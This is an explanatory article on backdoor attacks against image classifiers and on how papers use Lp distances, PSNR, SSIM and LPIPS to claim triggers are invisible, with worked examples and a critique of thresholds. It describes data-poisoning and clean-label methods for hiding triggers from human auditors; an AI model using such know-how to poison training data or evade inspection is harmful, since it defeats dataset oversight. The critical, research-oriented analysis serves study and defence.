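# Measuring whether image backdoor triggers are visible

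## What does it mean to call a backdoor trigger invisible?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". It learns to do this from a large collection of labeled pictures, called training data. A backdoor attack interferes with this learning so that the model behaves normally on ordinary pictures but returns the attacker's chosen label whenever a picture carries the trigger, which is a particular pattern or transformation.

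Many researchers who have published image backdoor attacks since 2017 call their triggers invisible, imperceptible or stealthy. Taken literally, these words mean that a person looking at the picture would notice nothing wrong. The evidence for this is often thin. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hide and Seek*, re-implemented twenty attacks on image classifiers, ten of them backdoor attacks, and remarked that very few attack papers had tested their images on human evaluators or even measured how far the altered images differed from the clean ones. Researchers who do offer evidence usually give a similarity score that software computes from two images, and occasionally a small test on people. We can't ask whether such a score predicts what a viewer notices until we know which image the viewer is looking at and what they can compare it with.

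### A sticker on a stop sign

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) attacked a system that finds and classifies U.S. traffic signs. Their dataset held 8,612 photographs of stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They pasted a small image, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign in some of the training photographs, and changed the label of the stop signs that carried it to "speed limit". They trained three models this way, one with a yellow square, one with a picture of a bomb and one with a picture of a flower.

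All three models classified more than 90% of the stop signs with the added image as speed-limit signs. The attack success rate is the percentage of such altered pictures that a model assigns to the attacker's class. On unaltered photographs, the models' average accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a model without a backdoor, so a customer who tested them on ordinary signs would have had no reason to reject them. Gu and colleagues then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it note stuck on it. The backdoored model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

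Let x be a clean picture with the correct label y, let T(x) be the same picture with the trigger, and let t be the attacker's target class. The backdoored model f gives f(x) = y on clean pictures and f(T(x)) = t on pictures with the trigger.

A backdoor attack can involve two kinds of altered image, which need not look alike. Poisoned images in the training data teach the model to respond to the trigger, and triggered images set the backdoor off when the model is in use. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked face recognition. In one version, they blended a pair of glasses into the training faces so faintly that they judged the pattern hard to make out, then showed the trained model faces with the same glasses at full strength. A faint pattern lowers the risk that somebody removes the poisoned image, and a strong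 one makes the backdoor more likely to fire. The "invisible" trigger in this attack is therefore invisible only in the training data. Measurements of visibility can thus depend on which images are used. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) compared ten attacks and singled out three in which the poisoned images differ less from their originals than the triggered images do. They ask authors to state which of the two they measured.

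Whether anyone sees the poisoned images depends on what access the attacker has. Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a model and receives the model without the images the firm added. Chen and colleagues assumed an insider who slips about 50 images into a collection of about 600,000, where a co-worker might find them.

### What triggers do to the pixels

A computer stores a colour picture as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, usually between 0 and 255. Triggers differ in which of these numbers they change and by how much.

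A patch, such as the yellow square in *BadNets*, overwrites a small region, so few pixels change but they change a great deal. The blended attack of Chen and colleagues mixes a second picture into the whole image, so that it shows through faintly everywhere. They tried a Hello Kitty cartoon and a picture of random noise. When they mixed both in at the same proportion, they could see the cartoon clearly, like a watermark, but found the noise hard to notice. This is only their own impression of example images, but it suggests that how visible a trigger is to a person doesn't depend on the proportion alone.

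Other attacks add a small amount of noise to nearly every pixel. AdvDoor, one of the attacks that Liu and colleagues re-implemented, uses the same noise pattern for many pictures. Liu and colleagues quote its inventors as calling the pattern "human imperceptible".

The trigger in *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) is a slight warp that shifts the contents of the image by smoothly varying amounts, with nothing added to the picture. Nguyen and Tran reasoned that people are very good at spotting something that does not belong in a picture but poor at recognising small geometric distortions. *BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) also relies on an argument about human vision. Its trigger is colour quantisation, which reduces the number of distinct colour values in the image. Rounding colours in this way can leave visible bands in smooth areas such as a sky, and the attack also applies dithering,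 a standard technique that scatters the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels.

Attacks in the last family don't limit the size of the change. An attacker can use a photo filter like Instagram's, which recolours the entire picture, as the trigger. Liu and colleagues included one such attack, which they call Instagram and which uses the Nashville filter. Nearly every pixel changes, many of them considerably, but the result looks like an ordinary filtered photograph.

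### The label as a giveaway

An auditor of training data, meaning anyone who examines images for manipulation, with or without software, can check each image's label as well as its pixels. *BadNets* uses dirty-label poisoning, in which the altered image receives a wrong label, the one the attacker wants the model to learn. Even if the trigger were too faint for anyone to find, an auditor who opened the folder of speed-limit signs would still find stop signs in it. No similarity score can detect this mislabeling, because the score is computed from two images and doesn't use their labels.

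Clean-label poisoning avoids mislabeled images. The attacker alters pictures that already belong to the chosen class and leaves their labels unchanged. In the traffic-sign case, the trigger would go on speed-limit signs that keep the label "speed limit". Nguyen and Tran say the purpose is to get past people who inspect labels. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) describes an early example, which uses wave-like stripes across the image as its trigger. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also cites the 2019 "label-consistent" attack of Turner and colleagues, which further alters the poisoned images, by adversarial perturbation or with a generative model, while keeping their labels plausible.

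A wrong label does not prove an attack. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.3% of the labels across ten image datasets are wrong, and 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, so a stop sign labeled as a speed limit may be an annotator's mistake. A wrong label can also reveal an attack only in the training data, because a triggered image reaches the finished model without a label. Anyone inspecting that image has only the pixels to go on.

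### Beside the original, or by itself

Calling a trigger invisible can mean that a viewer who sees the triggered image T(x) next to the reference image x cannot tell them apart. It can also mean that T(x) looks like a normal picture to a viewer who has never seen x. Liu and colleagues use "invisibility" only for the first property and call the second "visual benignness".

A trigger can be obvious beside the original image but unremarkable on its own. The photo filter's shift in colour is easy to see next to the original, but alone the result looks like any other filtered picture, and the viewers Liu and colleagues tested caught it far less often when they had no original. Glasses are an even clearer example. Abbasi and colleagues class them among the "semantic" triggers, which are natural attributes or accessories that have a meaning of their own in the scene. Viewers have no reason to object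 to the glasses, even though they can see them. Conversely, an alteration that no one could detect beside the original can still leave a picture that a viewer might flag, because some clean images, particularly tiny blurred ones, already look odd.

A viewer's ability to notice a trigger therefore depends on which images they have for comparison, and Liu and colleagues distinguish three cases. The informed viewer has the originals and can compare each suspect image with its own original. This is most likely the owner of a dataset who fears that someone has tampered with it. The knowledgeable viewer has clean images from the same dataset but not the originals of the suspect ones, and so knows what a typical traffic-sign photograph looks like but cannot check a particular photograph against its source. The referenceless viewer has neither the originals nor other clean images. Liu and colleagues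 have in mind novices who download a finished model from the internet. They expected these viewers to be the least able to notice triggers, but their results did not support this.

Invisibility in the sense of "no visible difference from the original" matters only to the informed viewer, who least needs to rely on eyesight. Someone with both files can have a computer subtract one from the other, which will reveal any changed pixel. Many triggered images also have no original. When Gu and colleagues photographed the stop sign with the Post-it note on it, there was no clean version of that photograph to compare it with. A driver or a safety inspector could only have judged whether the sign looked normal.

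### How the claim arose

The first backdoor papers paid little attention to whether people could see the trigger. In 2017, Gu and colleagues called backdoors stealthy because the backdoored model passes its accuracy tests and its inner workings are hard to interpret. The stickers they used as triggers were plainly visible, and they mentioned only in a footnote that an attacker, who can choose any trigger, could pick a less noticeable one.

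In December of that year, Chen and colleagues made this possibility a requirement. Their attacker had to use a pattern that is "hard to notice even by human beings", so that an inspector would be less likely to throw out the poisoned images and people who did not know the pattern could not exploit the backdoor themselves. To show that they had met the requirement, they printed examples and described what they could and could not see in them.

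Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, replaced such descriptions with numbers. They objected that the triggers of earlier attacks were often visible and would make an administrator who checked the images suspicious. They name a concurrent paper by Liao and colleagues that also aimed for subtler triggers. One of their own triggers hides a string of text in the lowest-order digits of the pixel values, where a change moves a colour by only a few steps out of 255. The other is a small pattern of noise. They defined invisibility through two scores that compare the original image with the one containing the trigger. PASS, the perceptual adversarial similarity score, aligns the two images and applies SSIM, a comparison of local brightness, contrast and structure in which 1 means identical. LPIPS measures the distance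 between the internal features that a neural network computes for the two images, and 0 means identical. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the hidden text scored 0.9997 on PASS and 0.00014 on LPIPS, while a patch in the style of *BadNets* scored 0.9714 and 0.0238. Li and colleagues took this to indicate that people would find the difference harder to see with the hidden text.

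That inference may well be right for a patch and a few altered digits. But both scores are computed against the original image, so at most they indicate what a viewer who has the original would notice. Li and colleagues motivated the work with an administrator who inspects pictures as they come in and will usually have nothing to compare them with. The pictures therefore need to look normal on their own, but the definition Li and colleagues use measures invisibility only in comparison with the original.

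Later authors kept the word "invisible" but changed which triggers it covered. Nguyen and Tran wrote in 2021 that people could easily spot existing triggers, such as stripes and simulated reflections, and proposed warping the image as a trigger that even a sharp-eyed viewer would miss. A year later Wang and colleagues listed patches and "image transformations" together as visible patterns, which on a plain reading includes warping. In 2026 Tajalli and colleagues still found stealthiness "inconsistently defined". Some authors mean that the trigger is hard to see, others that the poisoned images do not stand out in the model's internal features, that the backdoor is spread thinly over the model's parameters, or that a particular defence program fails to find it.

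## What do Lp distances, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS compute?

Researchers who use numbers to support a claim that a trigger is invisible usually report an Lp distance, PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS. Lp distances and PSNR depend only on how much each pixel value has changed, while SSIM and LPIPS also depend on the surrounding pixels.

As before, x is the reference image and x′ is the altered one. Each is a list of n numbers, where n is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 for a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels. In the examples below, the numbers run from 0 to 1 (the usual 0-to-255 values divided by 255). The difference between the images is δ = x′ − x, with entries δ₁ to δₙ.

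### Sizes for the pixel difference

An Lp distance boils the list δ down to one size. Four versions are common:

- L0 = the number of entries of δ that are not zero
- L1 = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|
- L2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)
- L-infinity = the largest |δᵢ|

L1 and L2 both follow the formula (|δ₁|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p), with p = 1 and p = 2. As p grows, the largest change increasingly dominates the sum, which is why the maximum is called L-infinity. L0 just counts the changed values and doesn't use this formula. Some authors count changed pixels instead, which can make L0 up to three times smaller for a colour image.

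One possible alteration of the 32×32 picture raises all three colour values by 0.8 in a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, changing 27 values. Its L2 distance is √(27 × 0.8²) = 4.16, and its L-infinity distance is 0.8. Another alteration adds noise that moves each of the 3,072 values up or down by 8/255, with the direction chosen at random. Its L2 distance is √(3,072 × (8/255)²) = 1.74, and its L-infinity distance is 8/255, or 0.031.

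The noise is the smaller change by L2 and L-infinity, but much the larger by L0 (3,072 values against 27) and L1 (96.4 against 21.6). The rankings differ because the distances measure different properties. L0 counts the values the attacker changed, while L-infinity is the largest change to any one value. Both plausibly matter to a viewer, but arithmetic doesn't determine how to weigh one against the other.

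None of the four Lp distances depends on where the changes are. If the patch's 27 changed values were scattered across the picture, the solid square would become isolated specks, but all four distances would stay the same. They would also stay the same if all 3,072 noise changes were made positive, although the grain would disappear and the picture would become uniformly a little brighter. Wang (not the Wang of *BppAttack*), Bovik and colleagues (2004), who introduced SSIM in *Image Quality Assessment*, attribute the problem to the fact that pooling errors in this way treats errors at different places as statistically independent. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph actually depend strongly on one another, and those dependencies carry the shapes of the objects.

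A small Lp distance therefore guarantees that a change is numerically small, but not that people can't see it. Li and colleagues shaped their noise trigger by penalising its L2, L0 or L-infinity size, and reasoned that people would have difficulty perceiving it because the penalty keeps the noise small. This must be right for the smallest changes, since a change of one level in 255 is hard for anyone to see. How small the noise must be to go unnoticed depends on its pattern and on the picture underneath, and δ alone contains no information about the picture.

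### PSNR is mean squared error in decibels

The mean squared error, or MSE, is the average of the squared changes:

MSE = (δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²) / n = L2² / n

PSNR puts this average on a logarithmic scale:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest value a pixel can take, which is 1 in these examples and 255 for ordinary image files. Because the formula divides by the error, a higher PSNR means a closer match. Cutting the MSE to a tenth adds 10 decibels (dB), and halving every pixel change adds about 6 dB. Two identical images have an MSE of 0, so they have no finite PSNR.

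PSNR expresses MSE on a logarithmic scale and adds nothing about human vision. Among images of the same size, it also gives the same ranking as L2, so reporting all three for one pair adds no information beyond reporting one. Unlike MSE and L2, PSNR doesn't depend on the scale of the pixel values. An L2 distance of 4.16 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 1,060 on a scale from 0 to 255, while the PSNR stays the same.

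The patch has a sum of squares of 27 × 0.64 = 17.28. Dividing by 3,072 gives an MSE of 0.0056 and a PSNR of 22.5 dB. The noise has an MSE of 0.00098 and a PSNR of 30.1 dB. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, the same patch still has a sum of squares of 17.28, but n is 49 times larger, at 150,528. The MSE therefore falls by a factor of 49, and the PSNR rises by 16.9 dB to 39.4 dB.

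| | Patch, 32×32 | Noise, 32×32 | Patch, 224×224 | Noise, 224×224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (values) | 27 | 3,072 | 27 | 150,528 |
| L1 | 21.6 | 96.4 | 21.6 | 4,722 |
| L2 | 4.16 | 1.74 | 4.16 | 12.2 |
| L-infinity | 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.8 | 0.031 |
| MSE | 0.0056 | 0.00098 | 0.00011 | 0.00098 |
| PSNR (dB) | 22.5 | 30.1 | 39.4 | 30.1 |

On the small picture the noise has the better PSNR, by 7.6 dB, and on the large one the patch does, by 9.3 dB, because the patch's PSNR rises with picture size while the noise's stays the same. PSNRs from attacks on small and large pictures are therefore comparable when the trigger is noise of fixed strength, but not when it is a patch of fixed size. The L2 ranking also reverses, but for the opposite reason: the patch's distance stays at 4.16 while the noise's grows with the number of values.

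Whether the patch is harder to see in the larger picture depends on the screen. If both pictures fill the same area, the patch in the larger one covers a forty-ninth of the space it covers in the smaller one, and a viewer may well overlook it. If the screen shows both at one image pixel per screen pixel, the patch is the same bright square in each. The PSNR formula includes neither display size nor viewing distance, so it gives 39.4 dB for the larger picture in both cases.

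Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MSE and PSNR are simple, have a clear physical meaning and are mathematically convenient for optimisation, but find that they match perceived quality poorly. One of their compressed photographs, of bikes, looks better than another, of caps, even though its PSNR is lower (33.47 dB against 34.56 dB). The bikes have many strong edges, where pixel errors are hard to reduce, but the compressed picture still looks acceptable.

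### SSIM compares neighbourhoods

Wang and colleagues altered one photograph of boats in five ways, adjusting each alteration until the MSE was 210 on the 0-to-255 scale, a PSNR of about 24.9 dB. They stretched the contrast, shifted the brightness, compressed the file, blurred the image, and added black and white dots. The five results differ drastically in quality despite having the same MSE. They attribute this to vision being adapted to extract structure from a scene. A simple formula can almost undo a contrast stretch, so the structure is still there, whereas blur and heavy compression permanently destroy detail.

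SSIM turns this idea into arithmetic. A window of 11 by 11 pixels slides across both images together. Within it, pixels near the centre count for more than those at the rim, with weights that follow a bell curve of standard deviation 1.5 pixels. At each stop the software computes five quantities:

- μ and μ′, the weighted mean brightness of the window in x and in x′
- σ and σ′, the standard deviations of the pixel values, which serve as a measure of contrast
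- cov, the covariance of the two windows, which is positive when light and dark areas fall in the same places

From these, Wang and colleagues build one comparison each for brightness, contrast and structure:

- brightness = (2μμ′ + C₁) / (μ² + μ′² + C₁)
- contrast = (2σσ′ + C₂) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)
- structure = (cov + C₃) / (σσ′ + C₃)

The brightness and contrast terms equal 1 when the two windows match and fall as they part. The structure term is, apart from the constant, the correlation coefficient of the two windows. It is close to 1 when the patterns rise and fall together and negative when light and dark have changed places. SSIM is the product of the three terms. With C₃ set to half of C₂, the contrast and structure terms merge and the product simplifies to

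SSIM = [(2μμ′ + C₁)(2cov + C₂)] / [(μ² + μ′² + C₁)(σ² + σ′² + C₂)]

The constants keep the fractions stable in very dark or very flat windows, where the denominators approach zero. They are C₁ = (K₁L)² and C₂ = (K₂L)², where K₁ = 0.01, K₂ = 0.03 and L is the range of the pixel values. For values from 0 to 1, this gives C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009. The score for the whole image is the average over all window positions, and it reaches 1 only when the images are identical. Software implementations sometimes differ from this definition. *Image Thresholding* (2026) notes that scikit-image, a widely used Python library, uses a window 7 pixels wide by default.

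#### Three changes with the same PSNR

Consider the ±8/255 noise in a single window where the picture has some texture, with a standard deviation σ of 0.1. Suppose the noise averages to zero over the window and has no relation to the picture. The mean brightness then stays the same, so the brightness term is 1. The variance of the noise adds to that of the picture, so σ′² = 0.01 + 0.00098, while the covariance is still σ² = 0.01. This gives

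SSIM = (0.02 + 0.0009) / (0.01 + 0.01098 + 0.0009) = 0.955

or about 0.96. In a flat window, such as a patch of clear sky, σ and the covariance are both 0, and the same noise gives

SSIM = 0.0009 / (0.00098 + 0.0009) = 0.48

If we replace the noise with a uniform brightening of 8/255 in a window whose mean is 0.5, contrast and structure don't change, so SSIM equals its brightness term, 0.998. All three cases have the same Lp distances and the same PSNR, 30.1 dB.

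The drop from 0.96 to 0.48 corresponds to an effect in human vision called contrast masking, in which busy texture hides noise that would stand out on a smooth surface. The brightness term corresponds to Weber's law, which says that the smallest change in light a person can notice grows roughly in proportion to the light already there. In a dark window with a mean of 0.05, the same 8/255 brightening lowers the term to 0.89, rather than 0.998.

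The score of 0.48 depends as much on the constant C₂ as on the noise, because in a flat window the score for noise of this kind reduces to C₂ / (C₂ + noise variance). Doubling K₂ to 0.06 would raise it to 0.79, while the textured window would stay at 0.96. Wang and colleagues call their constants "somewhat arbitrary" and report that their results were fairly insensitive to them, but those results came from compressed photographs. For faint noise over flat areas, the constant matters a good deal. The value of L matters even more. If L is left at 255 for images stored from 0 to 1, C₂ is 58.5 and almost any two images score close to 1.

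#### High scores for visible changes

A high SSIM is evidence that a picture's structure has survived, but weaker evidence that a viewer would see no difference. Among the five boat pictures, the one with shifted brightness scores 0.99 and the one with stretched contrast 0.92, against 0.69 to 0.77 for the others. Wang and colleagues write that the contrast-stretched picture is easily told from the original, but they count its high score as a success because they set out to predict quality, and a distortion can be plainly visible without being objectionable. In their main test, viewers rated 344 compressed images on a scale from "Bad" to "Excellent" and did not have to decide whether an image had been altered. A trigger that recolours the whole picture like a photo filter can therefore have a high SSIM and still be visible, since much of what it does is shift brightness and contrast.

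Averaging over windows also dilutes a local change, much as in PSNR. The 32×32 picture has 22 × 22 = 484 full window positions, and a 3×3 patch near the middle falls inside 169 of them. Even if SSIM dropped to 0 in all 169, the average would be 0.65. On the 224×224 picture, the same 169 windows are among 45,796, and the average could not fall below 0.996 unless some windows went negative. The original implementation also leaves windows that overlap the border out of the average, which, as *DSSIM* (2022) points out, can reduce the emphasis on pixels near the edge. A patch in the extreme corner of the small picture falls inside only 9 of the 484 windows, and always at the rim of the window, where the weights are lowest.

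SSIM's final score averages over all windows, which mostly hides a single odd square even when a viewer spots it. The map of scores at each window position, which the software computes before averaging, would show the square clearly. Wang and colleagues mention that windows could be weighted by how much they attract the eye, but they kept the weights equal.

The basic SSIM index also ignores colour. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) defines it between two luminance images, which record only brightness, and Wang and colleagues also tested it on luminance. Adding the colour components made little difference for their compressed photographs, but they warned against assuming the same for colour images in general. If a trigger changes only hue, SSIM computed on luminance alone is exactly 1.

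All the measures so far compare values or windows at the same position in the two images, so a small movement can produce a large error. If vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately black and white, move one pixel to the side, every value flips between 0 and 1. Ignoring the outermost column, the PSNR is 0 dB and the SSIM is about −1, yet the two images look the same when shown separately. An attack that warps the image, like *WaNet*, can have a mild form of this problem, and its images can score worse than they look.

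PASS, the score that Li and colleagues used, repairs part of this by aligning the images first:

PASS(x′, x) = SSIM(ψ(x′), x)

Here ψ is a homography, a transformation that keeps straight lines straight, like the one a flat picture undergoes when the camera moves. It can cancel a shift, a rotation or a change of perspective, but not a warp that varies across the image. It would also cancel a trigger that was itself a slight rotation, so that trigger would score as no change.

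### LPIPS compares what a network has learned to detect

Engineers who build image generators often judged how close a generated picture was to its target by feeding both to a network trained for classification and comparing the network's internal activations. This worked surprisingly well, and in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) wanted to know how closely such distances match human judgements.

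LPIPS uses an existing convolutional network, usually AlexNet, VGG or the much smaller SqueezeNet, all trained on the ImageNet photographs. Each layer slides a set of learned filters over the previous layer's output, and each filter produces a grid of responses called a channel. Filters in the first layer typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and those in later layers to textures and parts of objects.

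LPIPS first runs x and x′ through the same network and records the responses at several layers, five for AlexNet or VGG. The responses at layer k form a grid of height Hₖ and width Wₖ. Each position (i, j) has a list of numbers, one per channel, written aₖ(i, j) for the reference image x and a′ₖ(i, j) for the altered image x′.

The software then rescales every such list to length 1, and a hat marks the rescaled version. After this step only the proportions among the channels matter. Next it subtracts the two lists, multiplies the difference in each channel by that channel's weight, and takes the squared length of the result. Finally it averages over all positions in the grid and adds up the layers:

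d(x, x′) = Σₖ (1 / (HₖWₖ)) Σᵢⱼ ‖wₖ ⊙ (âₖ(i, j) − â′ₖ(i, j))‖²

The list wₖ contains the weights for layer k, and ⊙ means multiplication channel by channel.

For example, suppose a layer has two channels, and its responses at some position are (3, 4) for the reference image and (6, 8) for the altered one. Both rescale to (0.6, 0.8), so the distance is 0 even though the second response is twice as strong. If the altered image gives (4, 3) instead, the rescaled lists are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and with both weights at 1 the squared length of their difference is 0.08. Setting the second channel's weight to 0 reduces this to 0.04. With all weights at 1, the squared length is equivalent to a cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between the two lists.

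#### Where the weights come from

Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to human judgements. They cut 64 by 64 pixel crops from photographs and distorted each crop in two ways. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw the original crop with both distorted versions and chose the version closer to the original, taking about three seconds per choice. The distortions included shifts in lightness and colour, several kinds of noise, blur, small spatial warps and JPEG compression, alone and in combination, as well as flaws introduced by image-processing networks. The training set has about 151,000 of these triplets, with two judgements each.

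For each triplet, LPIPS gives two distances, d₀ and d₁, one for each distorted crop. A small auxiliary network G turns this pair into a predicted probability, and the fitting procedure adjusts the channel weights to reduce the loss

−h log G(d₀, d₁) − (1 − h) log(1 − G(d₀, d₁))

where h records the workers' choice, coded as 0 or 1, or 0.5 if the two disagreed. The loss is large when the prediction goes confidently against the people. Zhang and colleagues reset any weight that turned negative to 0, because a growing difference in some feature should never bring two images closer together. Once the fitting is done, G has served its purpose, and only d remains as the score.

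In "lin", the version that Li and colleagues adopted for their triggers, the classification network stays frozen and only the channel weights (1,152 for AlexNet and 1,472 for VGG) change. For AlexNet, about half of the weights ended up at exactly 0, and the share fell from 80% in the first layer to 28% in the fifth. The fitted measure thus discards most of the simplest filters and keeps most of the complex ones. Zhang and colleagues also tried retraining the whole network on the judgements. The retrained version did better on the distortions it had trained on but transferred less well to the output of real image-processing software.

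On that software's output, LPIPS with AlexNet weights agreed with people's choices 65.3% of the time, compared with 60.3% for L2 and 59.8% for SSIM. People agreed with one another 69.5% of the time.

#### What the distance means

LPIPS for the patch or the noise can't be calculated by hand because it depends on millions of learned weights in the network. Blur is the classic example of a change that looks large to people but produces a small L2 distance, and Zhang and colleagues observe that distances between deep features respond to blur more strongly than SSIM does. LPIPS also depends less on exact pixel positions because later layers pool information over wider areas.

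The workers, though, were asked which of two distorted crops was closer to the original, and many of the differences were visible in both. A measure can learn from such answers that one change is worse than another, but not the point at which a change becomes visible. No value of d marks that point, so a distance of 0.01 is not necessarily invisible. Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to measuring visibility. They showed an original crop for one second and a distorted one for another, with a quarter of a second between, and asked whether the two were the same. People answered "same" for 27.9% of the distorted pairs. Measures that did well on the ranking test tended to do well on this one too, with a correlation of 0.928 across measures. This supports the order in which LPIPS ranks changes, but it doesn't establish a threshold for visibility.

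None of the basic distortions used to train LPIPS pastes an object into the picture, as a patch or a pair of glasses does. Zhang and colleagues chose small crops partly to keep the meaning of the scene from influencing the judgements, so the weights could not be fitted to cases where a sticker looks wrong because of what it is or where it is. LPIPS also averages over positions, so, like MSE, it tends to shrink when the same patch sits on a larger picture.

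### Measures that work without the original

Every formula above uses both x and x′. Wang and colleagues call such measures full-reference, as distinct from no-reference or "blind" measures, which use only the suspect image, and reduced-reference measures, which also use a few features extracted from the original. Of the three kinds of viewer, only the informed one can compute a full-reference measure. The attacker always can, because they made x′ from x, and so can the researcher who writes the paper.

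No-reference quality scores typically check whether the statistics of one picture resemble those of ordinary photographs, and they respond to noise, blur and compression. A well-lit face with glasses would probably score well, while a clean photograph that was already blurred can score poorly. The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, compares two collections of images rather than two individual images. It runs both collections through a classification network called Inception and summarises each collection's features by their mean m and covariance matrix S. The distance is ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁S₂)^½), where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and it is 0 when the two summaries match. FID requires a set of clean images but not the original of each suspect one, which is the position of the knowledgeable viewer. It describes the collection as a whole and does not identify which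 pictures carry a trigger.

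## How do papers turn these numbers into a claim of invisibility?

Attack papers often go from a score to a claim of invisibility in one sentence beside a table. *DSBA* (2026), which presents an attack on image encoders, calls its PSNR values exceptionally high and infers that the added noise is "virtually imperceptible". Eight of the nine values lie between 32 and 38 dB, but the ninth is 23.15 dB. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) calls triggers like FTrojan's perceptually invisible because they have a low LPIPS, a PSNR above 40 dB and an SSIM of 1.00.

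Decibel values are easier to judge when converted to pixel changes. On the 0-to-255 scale, the typical (root-mean-square) change is 255 / 10^(PSNR/20), which is 2.6 levels at 40 dB and 17.7 levels at 23.15 dB. The two papers therefore use much the same word for errors that differ by a factor of seven. To know whether the word fits at 23 dB, we would need a threshold and evidence for it.

How researchers used the measure also matters. They can finish the trigger and then score it. They can instead set a limit in advance, such as an L-infinity distance of at most 8/255, and have software search for a trigger within that limit. They can also include the measure in the attacker's training objective, the quantity that the software minimises, so that the software keeps adjusting the trigger to improve the score.

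### A PSNR range taken from earlier attacks

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, describe a universal attack, meaning one with a separate trigger for every class, here all 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They wanted to improve on an earlier universal attack, Univ, whose triggers they call "visibly intrusive" and which has a PSNR of about 19 dB. They choose a PSNR level p and add this penalty to the training objective:

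max(0, p − PSNR)

The penalty disappears once the PSNR reaches p, and the software gains nothing by raising it further. Although it is formally a term in the objective, it therefore works as a limit. The finished triggers end up close to the chosen levels:

| Setting | PSNR (dB) | Typical change (levels of 255) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Univ | 19.30 | 27.6 | 0.824 | 0.297 |
| IU, p = 26 | 26.42 | 12.2 | 0.694 | 0.414 |
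| IU, p = 28 | 28.70 | 9.4 | 0.785 | 0.319 |
| IU, p = 30 | 30.00 | 8.1 | 0.895 | 0.280 |
| IU, p = 32 | 32.36 | 6.1 | 0.897 | 0.235 |
| IU, p = 34 | 34.10 | 5.0 | 0.906 | 0.191 |

Lin and colleagues chose a PSNR range of 26 to 34 dB because, they write, most other invisible attacks fall within it, and they cite three papers. The range is therefore based on the scores of attacks published as invisible, not on whether viewers notice the triggers. It also doesn't describe the cited attacks very well, since one of them, a 2025 attack on self-supervised models, has results from 23 to 47 dB.

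Papers also support the claim with example pictures. Lin and colleagues enlarge theirs in an appendix, since a trigger might seem invisible only because the printed picture is small. They judge the enlarged triggers imperceptible, but elsewhere they describe the trigger at 28 dB as "minimally visible".

The choice of PSNR as the limit also favours the new attack, and it doesn't guarantee good scores on other measures. At p = 26 the mean squared error is only about a fifth of Univ's, but both SSIM and LPIPS are worse. They are also worse at p = 28, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. If they had defined stealth by SSIM or LPIPS, both settings would have counted as more visible than Univ, the trigger they set out to improve on. IU probably scores worse because it adds noise, which damages local structure more than Univ's blended pattern does for the same pixel error.

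### Where the LPIPS threshold of 0.5 comes from

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) write that people can generally perceive a change when LPIPS exceeds 0.5. All their alternative triggers, meaning patterns other than the original one that set off the same backdoor, score below 0.29, which they describe as "well within the imperceptibility threshold". Stealth isn't their main concern, and they report these scores in an appendix.

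They cite *R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) for the figure of 0.5. That paper proposes a version of LPIPS that is harder to manipulate, and it attributes the figure to *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020).

Laidlaw and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk about seven types of adversarial perturbation, each at several strengths. These perturbations are changes designed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. LPIPS correlated well with the workers' judgements across all seven types. This is evidence that a higher LPIPS tends to mean a more noticeable change, but it doesn't by itself show that one cut-off works for every picture. Laidlaw and colleagues note in their definition of the perceptibility threshold that it may depend on the image.

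Laidlaw and colleagues also compute LPIPS on a different scale. They leave out the weights that Zhang, Isola and colleagues fitted to human choices, and they take the square root of the final sum, which the standard formula does not. If we ignore the weights, their distance of 0.5 becomes 0.25 on the standard scale. The alternative triggers that Abad and colleagues found for TinyImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs, score between 0.278 and 0.287, so they would count as perceptible. In practice we can't ignore the weights, because they change the scale again by an amount that varies with the image, but the conversion shows that the 0.5 figure can't be carried over directly from one version to the other.

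Even on the right scale, if every change above 0.5 is visible, it doesn't follow that changes below 0.5 are invisible. Abad and colleagues also measured an LPIPS of 0.018 for a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the corner of a CIFAR-10 picture. A Hello Kitty picture blended in at 20% has 0.019, and the triggers of Univ, which Lin and colleagues find visibly intrusive, have 0.297. All three scores are below 0.5, so that threshold would count these triggers as invisible.

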